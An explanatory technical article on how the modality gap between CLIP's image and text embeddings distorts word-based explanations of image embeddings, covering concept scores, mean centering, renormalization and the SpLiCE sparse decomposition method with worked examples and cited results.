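# How the modality gap distorts text-based explanations of image embeddings

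## CLIP embeddings, the modality gap and explanation by text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other turns text into a list of the same length, so a program can compare a photograph with a sentence by simple arithmetic. Each list is called an embedding and can be treated as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with several hundred dimensions. CLIP and similar models, such as the open reimplementation OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP, are used in image search, image classification and systems that generate images from text.

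The individual numbers in an embedding have no evident meaning, so researchers explain an image embedding by comparing it with the embeddings of words and choosing the words that fit best. CLIP puts images in one region of the embedding space and texts in another, so a picture of a dog and the word "dog" are in different places. Researchers call this separation the modality gap (a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text). The gap affects every comparison between an image and a word, so it can change which words appear in an explanation and how much weight they get.

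### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so the only training signal was which text had appeared with which image.

Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 images and their captions. The encoders process the batch, and the procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives more than a billion pairs. Only 32,768 of these match an image with its own caption. The procedure then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of the rest. Researchers call this contrastive training because it evaluates each caption only relative to the others in the batch.

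The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product, and the squared distance between two embeddings equals 2(1 − cos). The caption with the highest cosine to an image is therefore also the nearest to it. In 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP embeddings, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3, which would be weak in two dimensions, is a substantial similarity.

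For an image xᵢ whose true caption is yᵢ, the quantity that training pushes down is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A matching formula starts from each caption and runs over the images, and the full loss averages the two. The number τ, the temperature, sets how much a small lead in similarity counts for. Training adjusts τ as well, and in CLIP it ends up at 1/100. At that setting a caption that leads another by only 0.05 in cosine gets about 148 times its probability.

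Once trained, the encoders can sort images into categories they were not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each category name into a short phrase, embeds the phrases with the text encoder and the image with the image encoder, and picks the category whose phrase has the highest cosine with the image. For example, OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, describes telling dogs from cats by comparing two short captions, one naming each animal, and checking which of them CLIP matches more strongly with the picture. Zero-shot classification works well for a method that needs no labelled examples. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) used as a baseline an OpenCLIP model that classified 55% of ImageNet photographs correctly among 1,000 categories, where guessing would get 0.1%.

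CLIP's classification of an image is sensitive to the wording of the phrases it is compared with. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows an image that CLIP classifies as a dog when the phrases begin "a photo of a" and as a frog when they begin "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce some models' accuracy by more than 6%. Any method that uses a phrase's embedding to represent a concept has the same sensitivity.

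### Why a shared space invites explanation in words

Before CLIP, a researcher who wanted to know whether a vision model represented "striped" typically had to gather striped and unstriped images and compare the model's responses. With CLIP, the researcher can encode the word "striped" and compare the resulting vector directly with an image's embedding, because training has made that comparison meaningful. The text encoder accepts any phrase, so testing thousands of concepts takes little more work than testing one.

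The practice assumes that the image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same content. Bhalla and colleagues list this among the conditions under which an image embedding decomposes neatly into words, and they add that CLIP's encoders do not fully meet it.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues gave the first systematic description of the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in "completely separate regions" of the embedding space, and that the same separation occurs in contrastive models that pair text with video, medical images or amino-acid sequences.

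One measurement of the modality gap used 5,000 captioned images from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions. The average of the image embeddings is the image mean, μI, and the average of the text embeddings is the text mean, μT. Their difference, μI − μT, is the mean offset, which has a length of 0.82 in CLIP. For comparison, two unit-length embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart.

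The gap also shows up in average cosine similarities. When Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of MSCOCO embeddings, the average was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about 0 between an image and a caption. So two unrelated photographs are, on average, closer in CLIP's embedding space than a photograph and a randomly chosen caption. Liang and colleagues got higher averages with OpenAI's CLIP, 0.47 among images and 0.51 among texts. The main experiments of Bhalla and colleagues used OpenCLIP, which may account for the difference.

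The mean offset can be calculated from these averages. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine within a large group is the squared length of the group's mean, and the average cosine across two groups is the dot product of their means. The figures from Bhalla and colleagues imply a squared offset of about 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0 = 0.6, or a length of about 0.77, close to the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured directly.

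The largest single difference among pooled image and text embeddings is whether an item is an image or a text. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, identified the direction along which the pooled embeddings vary most in 23 combinations of model and dataset, drawn from CLIP and SigLIP. That direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared length of the mean offset between images and texts, and an item's position along it separated images from texts perfectly. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that two of an embedding's several hundred coordinates are enough to separate them without error.

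The mean offset is only the part of the gap that is the same for every input. Removing it can leave the image and text distributions with different shapes, different spreads, or different arrangements of neighbouring points. This remaining difference is the residual mismatch. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six models, including SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and concluded that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not all of it. When they moved the image and text embeddings to a common centre, captions still lay noticeably farther from the nearest images than other images did. They attribute the remainder to information that is present in only one modality. For example, an image embedding may encode that a picture is badly cropped, which captions seldom mention, and a text embedding may encode patterns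 in how people write names.

The modality gap persists in larger models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that, across a series of models trained on the same 12-million-pair dataset, the mean offset shrinks roughly steadily as either encoder grows, but rises slightly when the largest image encoders are paired with the largest text encoders.

### Why training does not close it

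Contrastive training pulls true pairs together, but it can still leave images and texts in different regions because its loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. At a temperature of 1/100, the right caption gets a probability of 99%, and the loss is close to zero. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.75 would give the same result. Training therefore rewards the correct ranking within a batch, by a margin that is large compared with the temperature.

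Chowers and colleagues illustrate the point with three "images" and three "texts" as dots on a plane. The loss is lowest when every dot lies on top of its partner. But it is practically the same when the two groups are well apart, provided each dot's partner is also its nearest neighbour in the other group. The gradient, which determines how training moves the dots, is practically zero there too, so training does little to bring the groups together.

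Closing the modality gap can increase CLIP's loss. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other along the mean offset, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature, the original distance of 0.82 had the lowest loss of all the distances they tried. At higher temperatures, a smaller gap gave a lower loss. This experiment applied rigid shifts to the embeddings of a trained model, in batches of only 50, so it doesn't show how the gap would change during training. They therefore also trained two small models from scratch on MSCOCO. In one, they first rotated the text embeddings almost exactly onto the image embeddings, and the mean offset grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training. In the other, which had an ordinary initialization, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

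Researchers dispute the cause of the modality gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to random starting weights that confine each encoder's output to its own narrow cone, which training then preserves. Schrodi and colleagues trace it to captions that leave out most of what their images contain. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) attributes it to the loss itself, which at low temperature drove apart two encoders that started with identical weights and received only images. Chowers and colleagues write that a clear explanation "remains elusive" despite earlier proposals, and offer their own proof that the loss can preserve an initial gap.

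### Four ways to read an image embedding with text

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) lists explaining visual embeddings in terms people can understand among the problems that image-text models add to those of language models. Researchers have used CLIP's text encoder to address this problem in four ways.

Scoring takes the cosine or dot product between an image embedding and a text direction (the embedding of a word or phrase, used as an axis). The result, called the concept score, is used as a measure of how strongly the image expresses that concept. Decomposing, as in SpLiCE, approximates the whole image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text directions from a fixed vocabulary of words. Explaining variance applies to one component of the image encoder, such as an attention head, and finds the phrases whose directions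 account for most of the variation in that component's output over many images. Naming a learned feature starts with directions found in the embeddings without any text, for instance by a sparse autoencoder, and gives each direction the word whose embedding is closest to it.

All four compare something from the image side with something from the text side, but they use the comparison differently, so the gap may distort them in different ways or to different degrees.

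### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, and faithful if its words match what the embedding encodes. The two are easy to confuse because people usually judge an explanation by checking its words against the photograph. When Bhalla and colleagues asked people to rate how relevant explanations were to an image and how informative they were, the ratings measured plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model. For example, one can rebuild the embedding from the words and measure how close it is to the original, or remove a concept from the embedding and check whether the model's output changes as it should.

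In Bhalla and colleagues' decompositions of ImageNet photographs of kimonos, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every photograph in the category showed a real person. The word is wrong as a description of the pictures, but the researchers take it as a sign of bias in CLIP's representation of people in kimonos or in the captions CLIP learned from. If they are right, an editor who replaced "doll" with "woman" would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. The word could also have come from the limits of the vocabulary, or from a mismatch between the image and text embeddings unrelated to kimonos, and the photographs alone are not enough to determine the cause.

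## How a constant offset between images and text changes scores and rankings

In a concept score, the image embedding and the text direction each include the average of their own modality, which does not depend on the particular image or word. Separating out these averages lets us work out which rankings they can change.

### The four terms of a concept score

Write an image embedding as v = μI + a. Here μI is the image mean, and a is the part that distinguishes this image from the average image. In the same way, write the embedding of word j as t_j = μT + b_j, where μT is the text mean, taken here over the vocabulary, and b_j is the part that distinguishes the word. Multiplying out gives four terms:

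v·t_j = μI·μT + a·μT + μI·b_j + a·b_j

The term μI·μT is the same for every image and every word, so it only sets the general level of the scores. The term a·μT depends only on the image, and it raises or lowers all of that image's scores together, according to how close the image lies to text in general. The term μI·b_j depends only on the word, so it shifts each word's score by the same amount for every image and favors the same words each time. Only a·b_j depends on both, so it is the only term that can reflect how well a particular word fits a particular image.

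Most text-based explanations rank words for one image. The difference between the scores of two words is

v·t_j − v·t_k = μI·(b_j − b_k) + a·(b_j − b_k)

Comparing two words for the same image cancels the two terms that do not depend on the word, but the image mean remains. If word j fits the average image much better than word k, j can rank above k even for a picture that k describes better. Zero-shot classification has the same bias because it ranks class phrases for one image.

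Ranking images for one word is a different matter. Researchers do this when they look for the pictures that best express "striped", for example. Comparing v with a second image, v′ = μI + a′, gives

v·t_j − v′·t_j = (a − a′)·μT + (a − a′)·b_j

When images are ranked for a single word, μI·b_j is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect their order. The text mean can still distort this ranking, because a·μT varies from image to image. An image that lies unusually close to text in general will rank high for many unrelated words.

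Comparing how strongly two images favour "dog" over "closeup" cancels both means, μI and μT. Subtracting one image's word difference from the other's leaves (a − a′)·(b_j − b_k). This can show how two images differ, but an explanation of a single image has no second image to subtract.

### A worked example

In a three-dimensional example, the first axis stands for dogs, the second for close-up framing, and the third mostly separates images (positive values) from text (negative values). The image mean is (0, 0, 0.8). A picture of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the vocabulary has two words, "dog" at (0.6, 0, −0.8) and "closeup" at (0, 0.995, −0.1).

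The picture agrees with "dog" on the first axis and has nothing in common with "closeup". Yet its score with "dog" is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and its score with "closeup" is −0.08, so the wrong word wins. The text mean is the average of the two words, (0.3, 0.4975, −0.45), and the four terms come to:

| Word | μI·μT | a·μT | μI·b_j | a·b_j | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.18 | −0.28 |
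| "closeup" | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.08 |

The last term is 0.36 higher for "dog", but μI·b_j is 0.56 higher for "closeup". The 0.56 difference comes entirely from the third axis, where "closeup" is nearer to the images than "dog" is. This difference would be the same for a picture of a cat or a bridge.

The offset also makes a nonnegative least-squares fit fail. This fit rebuilds the image embedding from the words, using weights of zero or more. Both words have a negative dot product with the image, so adding any positive amount of either moves the sum farther from the image. The best fit therefore gives both words a weight of zero and explains nothing about the image. The example exaggerates the problem, since many real image-text cosines are positive, but Bhalla and colleagues give the modality gap as their reason for centering embeddings before decomposing them.

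### What subtracting each mean changes

Subtracting the text mean from every word replaces t_j with b_j, and the score becomes μI·b_j + a·b_j. Every word's score has changed by the same amount, v·μT, so the order of the words is exactly what it was. Subtracting the image mean replaces v with a. The score becomes a·μT + a·b_j, and the bias towards particular words has gone. In the example:

| Mean subtracted | Terms left | "dog" | "closeup" |
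|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | all four | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Text mean | μI·b_j + a·b_j | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Image mean | a·μT + a·b_j | 0.36 | 0 |
| Both | a·b_j | 0.18 | −0.18 |

"Closeup" leads by 0.20 with or without text centering. "Dog" leads by 0.36 once the image mean is gone, and subtracting the text mean as well does not alter that lead. It does alter the scores themselves, which matters to any method that uses their size or sign. With only the image mean subtracted, "closeup" scores 0, as one would expect of a word unrelated to the picture. With both subtracted it scores −0.18, because the score now compares each word with the average of the vocabulary. (In a vocabulary of two words, centering always turns one into the exact opposite of the other, so the symmetry here is an artefact of the small example.)

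Ranking images by one word reverses the roles of image and text centering. Image centering changes every image's score by the same amount, μI·t_j, so it cannot alter the order. Text centering can, because it subtracts a·μT, which varies with the image embedding a.

These results depend on moving the averages to the origin, which closing the modality gap does not necessarily do. Shifting the images and words to a shared mean m, somewhere between the two original means, makes the mean offset zero. But the score still contains m·b_j, which raises the scores of words close to m for every image. The bias disappears for every possible vocabulary only if the image mean is zero.

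Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, propose subtracting half of each mean, which gives the score (v − ½μI)·(t_j − ½μT). This leaves a·b_j whole and halves a·μT and μI·b_j. In the example, "dog" would score 0.04 and "closeup" −0.04, so half the correction is just enough to rank "dog" higher. The factor of one half comes from the way they approximate CLIP's training loss. They replace the non-matching captions with their mean in one half of the loss and the non-matching images with their mean in the other, then average the two results, so each mean is halved. Because this derivation is about approximating the training loss, it doesn't justify keeping half the bias in an explanation.

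Image centering also makes each score relative to the images used to calculate the mean. Replacing the image mean μI with another, μI′, changes the score of word j by (μI − μI′)·t_j, which differs from word to word. For example, if most of the reference images show people, the image mean will point partly towards "person", and subtracting it will lower that word's score for a portrait. The explanation then describes how the portrait differs from the reference images, which may not match what it shows.

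### The same terms in trained models

Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, encountered the word bias while trying to choose good phrase templates for zero-shot classification without labelled images. They rated each template by how high its class phrases scored with the images, assuming that a suitable template would produce high scores. Four of the ten highest-rated templates for ImageNet contained the word "person", which has little to do with most ImageNet categories.

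They suggest two causes. Words for people are very common in training captions, and people also appear in many test images whose category is something else, such as a bowling alley. To correct for this, they subtract each phrase's average score over a reference set of images. The average of v·t_j over these images is μI·t_j, so the corrected score is (v − μI)·t_j, which is image centering without renormalization. For μI, they used the midpoint of two image means, one from 20,000 web images and one from the test images.

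As a check, they correlated how often a word appears in a large caption dataset with its average score over ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.09 before they subtracted the web images' average and −0.03 afterwards. Even before the subtraction, word frequency accounted for less than 1% of the variation in average scores, so if μI·b_j varies substantially between words, most of that variation must have other sources.

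The opposite bias, towards particular images, appears in image search. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, used MSCOCO captions as queries and counted how often CLIP returned each image as the best match. One image ranked first for 162 captions, although only a few described it. A large a·μT would produce this pattern. Their correction reduced the largest count from 162 to 48. It takes each image's average score with its closest reference captions and subtracts a multiple of that average from the image's scores. If the average covered all the reference captions and the multiple were 1, the method would subtract v·μT, which is text centering. They use only the closest captions because methods that subtract a single mean are fast but less accurate. An image can therefore rank first too often for reasons that the text mean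 does not capture, such as lying in a crowded part of the space.

In the third case, a search ranks images and texts together. For a text query t_q, replacing a text result with an image that has the same content changes the score by (μI − μT)·t_q. Based on the average cosines that Bhalla and colleagues measured, the image scores about 0.3 lower than the text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, isolated this penalty by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. They rated search quality from 0 to 1, based on the ten highest-ranked results. CLIP scored 0.22 when every document was text and 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked above the screenshots. It scored 0.36 when every document was a screenshot, where the penalty was the same for all candidates and no longer affected their order.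 To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a score of zero, which put them all at the bottom of the ranking. The resulting search-quality curve closely matched CLIP's.

An explanation that ranks only words for an image avoids this penalty because all the candidates are text, but some words still have a built-in scoring advantage over others. The good result with screenshots alone is therefore weak evidence that word rankings are sound.

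### When the bias vanishes

The word bias is zero if the image mean is at right angles to every b_j, meaning that words do not differ along the direction of the average image. The worked example does not meet this condition because "dog" and "closeup" have different values on the third axis. If both values were −0.8, with "closeup" at (0, 0.6, −0.8), "dog" would score −0.28 and "closeup" −0.64, so "dog" would rank higher without centering.

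Researchers usually put the condition in terms of the mean offset, which should be orthogonal to the directions that carry meaning. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, prove a result of this kind about classifiers. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Every image embedding differs from the embedding of its caption by the same vector g.
2. All image embeddings have the same dot product with g, so images do not differ along it.
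3. Apart from their component along g, the image embeddings average to zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on image embeddings gives exactly the same output for an image and for its caption. This holds when the classifier is trained with a squared-error loss, class labels shifted to average zero, and a penalty on large weights. They split the loss into two parts. One part depends only on the weights at right angles to g, and the other grows with the size of the weights along g. Training therefore sets the weights along g to zero, so the classifier's output doesn't depend on g, which is the only difference between the embeddings of an image and its caption.

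A text direction has not gone through any such training and may well have a component along g. But under the same three assumptions, at least when the texts are captions, the components of images and texts along g add the same constant to every concept score, so all rankings depend on content. Without the third assumption, the image mean has a part that does not lie along g, and this part can favour some words even if g favours none.

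Zhang and colleagues measured how closely CLIP meets these assumptions on MSCOCO. For individual pairs, the difference between image and caption has an average length of 1.18 and an average cosine of 0.70 with the mean offset. The constant vector therefore accounts for only about half of the squared length (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest varies from pair to pair. The approximation is much better for averages over a class of objects, where the cosine is 0.94. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also find a large remainder in *The Geometry of Compromise*. After centering and renormalizing, matched images and captions had an average cosine of only about 0.32. No constant vector can remove this mismatch, which affects a·b_j itself.

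The evidence for orthogonality is the cosine between centered image embeddings and the mean offset, which Zhang and colleagues report as 0.00 ± 0.06. The average is uninformative, because subtracting the mean from the images forces it close to zero. The spread of 0.06 is informative, and it is small, but CLIP is sensitive to small differences. If words varied along the image mean to the same degree, μI·b_j would typically be about 0.03 above or below zero. At CLIP's temperature, a phrase that scores 0.03 higher than another is about 20 times as probable. However, Zhang and colleagues measured images, and single words from a vocabulary may behave differently.

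The third assumption holds less well. With the component along g removed, the coordinates of the average image embedding have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Over this CLIP model's 512 coordinates, deviations of that size add up to a vector of length 0.02 × √512, or about 0.45. By comparison, the cosines from Bhalla and colleagues imply an image mean of length 0.55 in OpenCLIP. A good part of the image mean therefore seems to lie outside the direction of the offset, and the orthogonality measurement does not cover that part.

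The classifier results are consistent with the assumptions being only roughly true. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Some of the drop occurs because captions often leave objects out. But centering both modalities raised the caption score to 61.7%, so the difference between their means also accounts for some of it.

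Dhimoïla and colleagues give a more general proposition, which does not require the modality part to be the same for every image. They split an image embedding into a part ω that carries modality-specific information and a part γ, at right angles to ω, that carries content shared with text. Removing ω preserves the ranking of a set of unit-length candidates if ω has the same dot product with all of them, because that common amount cancels when you subtract one candidate's score from another's.

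If the candidates' dot products with ω differ by at most ε, any two candidates whose content scores are more than ε apart keep their order. The order of two candidates reverses exactly when ω and γ rank them oppositely and the margin from ω is larger. In the worked example, ω is the image mean and γ is a. "Closeup" scores 0.56 higher than "dog" on ω, and "dog" scores 0.36 higher than "closeup" on γ, so the order reverses.

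Dhimoïla and colleagues are inconsistent about which case applies to real models. They write in one passage that visual and textual information are almost orthogonal in practice, which guarantees that rankings stay the same, but in another that the effect of ω varies considerably between candidates and can change rankings dramatically. Their retrieval results mostly support the first statement. Removing the modality-specific part changed how often the first result was correct by less than 2 percentage points in five of six models, although it lowered this rate by 12 points in the smallest CLIP model. These tests used full captions, and an image's true caption usually matches its content much better than the others do. Two words that both partly fit an image may differ much less in how well they match it, and then a smaller bias is enough to reverse their order.

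### Renormalizing after centering

After centering, the dot product and the cosine are no longer the same number, because a and b_j vary in length. Many methods therefore rescale the centered vectors to length 1, as Bhalla and colleagues do with both the image and the vocabulary. The score becomes

a·b_j / (‖a‖ ‖b_j‖)

Dividing by ‖a‖ multiplies all of an image's scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking of words for that image. It can change the ranking of images for a word, because an image close to the image mean has a short a, and its scores are multiplied by a larger number than those of an unusual image.

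Dividing by ‖b_j‖ rescales each word's score by a different factor, so it can change the word ranking. The squared length of b_j is 1 − 2μT·t_j + ‖μT‖², which is smallest for words close to the text mean. Suppose ‖μT‖² is 0.3, and two words have dot products of 0.5 and 0.1 with the text mean. Their centered lengths are about 0.55 and 1.05, so renormalization multiplies the more typical word's score by nearly twice the factor it applies to the other's.

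Text centering without image centering can therefore reorder the words for an image, but only if renormalization follows. Renormalization divides each score by a positive length, which never changes its sign, so two words can trade places only if their centered scores are both positive or both negative. In the worked example, text centering gives −0.10 for "dog" and 0.10 for "closeup", so renormalization cannot put "dog" ahead, and image centering is still necessary.

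Renormalization can also bring back a little of the bias that centering removed. The centered image vectors a average to zero over the reference images, but dividing each vector by its own length generally makes the mean nonzero. Words close to this new mean again get higher scores on average.

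## Sparse decompositions of an image embedding into words

SpLiCE, the sparse decomposition method of Bhalla and colleagues, describes ImageNet's photographs of curly-coated retrievers with words such as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", a fair description of a black retriever with a poodle's coat. A concept score rates each word separately, but SpLiCE fits the weights of all the words together to reconstruct one embedding. An error in one word's score can therefore change the weights of the others.

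### Building the vocabulary and fitting the weights

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images on which developers have trained many CLIP models. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out captions unsuitable for work, then took the most frequent single words and two-word phrases. They removed entries until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose embedding was nearly the average of its two words' embeddings. This left 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

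The next step deals with the modality gap. SpLiCE subtracts the image mean μI, estimated on MSCOCO photographs, from the image embedding v, and subtracts the vocabulary's own mean μT from each word embedding t_j. It then rescales everything to length 1:

z = (v − μI) / ‖v − μI‖

c_j = (t_j − μT) / ‖t_j − μT‖

Without centering, as in the earlier dog example, a fit that can only add words may find none it can use. SpLiCE then chooses weights w_j, all zero or positive, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

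‖Σⱼ w_j c_j − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ w_j

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum of words and the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which makes most weights exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues also rule out negative weights, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. This is a nonnegative lasso. A larger λ gives a shorter list, and they set it so that most images get between 5 and 20 words. They cite earlier research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

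To get back to an ordinary CLIP embedding, SpLiCE rescales the weighted sum to length 1, adds the image mean and rescales again. The first rescaling discards the length of v − μI, but this has very little effect on the result. If the image mean has a length of 0.55, as the average cosines imply, a perfect fit would return an embedding with a cosine of about 0.997 to the original.

### How words compete for weight

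The lasso approximates the image embedding with a weighted sum of word embeddings, leaving a remainder. In the best fit, every word with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly λ with this remainder, and every other word has a dot product of λ or less.

Suppose λ is 0.15 and an image has a cosine of 0.40 with "lake" and 0.34 with "pond", after centering. The two words have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. "Lake" gets a weight of 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The remainder then has a dot product of 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.14 with "pond". This is below 0.15, so "pond" gets a weight of zero and doesn't appear in the explanation, even though it fits the image nearly as well as "lake".

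Suppose a mismatch between images and text raises the score of "pond" by 0.06. The two words then tie, and each gets a weight of about 0.14. If the mismatch raises that score by 0.13 instead, "pond" gets 0.32 and the weight of "lake" falls to zero. A modest error in one cosine can therefore change which words the fit selects. A mismatch that lowers every word's score by the same amount has the same effect as a larger λ, so it shrinks the weights and usually shortens the list.

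### What an exact decomposition requires

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together would make an image embedding a sparse sum of word embeddings:

1. Each image or text involves only a few of the possible concepts.
2. CLIP encodes these concepts and ignores everything else, such as camera angle, lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so that each concept contributes its own vector in proportion to how strongly it is present.
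4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same embedding for the same concepts.

The proof uses the second and third conditions to write an image embedding as a weighted sum of image-side concept vectors. The first condition implies that few of the weights are above zero, and the fourth lets us replace each image-side vector with the matching text-side vector. The proof also uses a fifth assumption, that the text-side vector of a concept is the embedding of its word.

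The modality gap breaks the fourth condition. In the simplest case, every image embedding equals the text-side sum plus a constant vector g:

v = Σᵢ ωᵢ tᵢ + g

Here ωᵢ is the amount of concept i in the image. The words now have to account for g as well, which has nothing to do with this image. Subtracting the image mean removes g, but it also subtracts the average amount of each concept, ω̄ᵢ:

v − μI = Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ω̄ᵢ) tᵢ

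Some of the new weights are negative. For example, if people are common in the reference photographs, an exact decomposition of an empty beach gives "person" a small negative weight. SpLiCE allows only nonnegative weights, so centering makes its decomposition approximate even in this ideal case.

An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues fits this account. Allowing negative weights brought the rebuilt embeddings slightly closer to the originals, but the negative weights often belonged to words for things that were not in the picture. The researchers therefore kept the weights nonnegative, which made the word lists match human captions better.

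They consider the third condition, linearity, the most critical. To test it, they placed two photographs in opposite corners of a blank canvas, embedded the result, and found the weighted sum of the photographs' separate embeddings that was closest to it. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But the weighted sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the canvas's embedding, so about 42% of that embedding's squared length (1 − 0.76²) was not a mixture of the two. The same test on pairs of captions gave a cosine of 0.88. Some of the loss for images may come from the smaller pictures and the blank space. The modality gap cannot have caused it, because the image test used only image embeddings.

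### The ablation and the accuracy tests

Bhalla and colleagues changed one part of SpLiCE at a time to see which parts matter. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they measured zero-shot accuracy with the rebuilt embeddings and the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original embeddings. On MSCOCO, they measured semantic relevance by comparing SpLiCE's words with the words of human captions, using the Hausdorff distance. This is the greatest distance from any word in either set to the nearest word in the other.

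Removing the alignment step made all three measures worse, which is good evidence that the gap damages sparse decompositions in practice. Because the whole step was removed at once, the test does not show how much each mean contributes. Replacing the vocabulary with concepts written by a language model also significantly reduced accuracy and cosine similarity.

With the full method, zero-shot accuracy stayed close to that of the original embeddings on some datasets and fell on others:

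| Dataset | Words per image | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 20–35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 512 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

SpLiCE loses no accuracy at 512 words per image, but that is as many words as the embedding has dimensions, and the list is too long to be read as an explanation. ImageNet is harder with short lists. Many of its categories are animals with no common one- or two-word name, such as the red-breasted merganser. Accuracy rose significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the category names to the vocabulary.

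Later comparisons found larger losses in accuracy. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.9% on ImageNet for SpLiCE, against 61.9% for the CLIP model it used. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 ImageNet categories, using a score that averages accuracy over two groups of categories. SpLiCE scored 0.39 and CLIP scored 0.69. Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE with its default settings on a different CLIP model, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, the claim that words preserve accuracy holds best for everyday categories with short names.

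### Edits, comparisons and ratings

If the weights carry the information their words suggest, setting a weight to zero should remove that information and leave the rest. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by setting the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 at detecting glasses and from 0.97 to 0.96 at classifying gender. With a classifier trained on the weights, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

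The edit shows that the two words carry much of the information about glasses in the rebuilt embedding. It is weaker evidence about the original embedding, because SpLiCE discards whatever the words could not rebuild, and that part might also contain information about glasses. Subtracting the "glasses" component from the original embedding and repeating the classification would test this.

In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds appear against land, so a classifier trained on it tends to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. A similar edit, deleting words such as "bamboo", "forest" and "rainforest", raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land by one percentage point.

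SpLiCE's descriptions of whole datasets are also convincing, and Bhalla and colleagues checked several of them against the photographs. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for CIFAR100's "woman" category but were rare for "man", and at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed bikinis, underwear or partial undress. In a set of car photographs, the weights on "convertible" and "yellow" roughly followed the true share of such cars from year to year. These are easier tests than explaining a single photograph, because a constant bias towards a word largely cancels when groups of images are compared.

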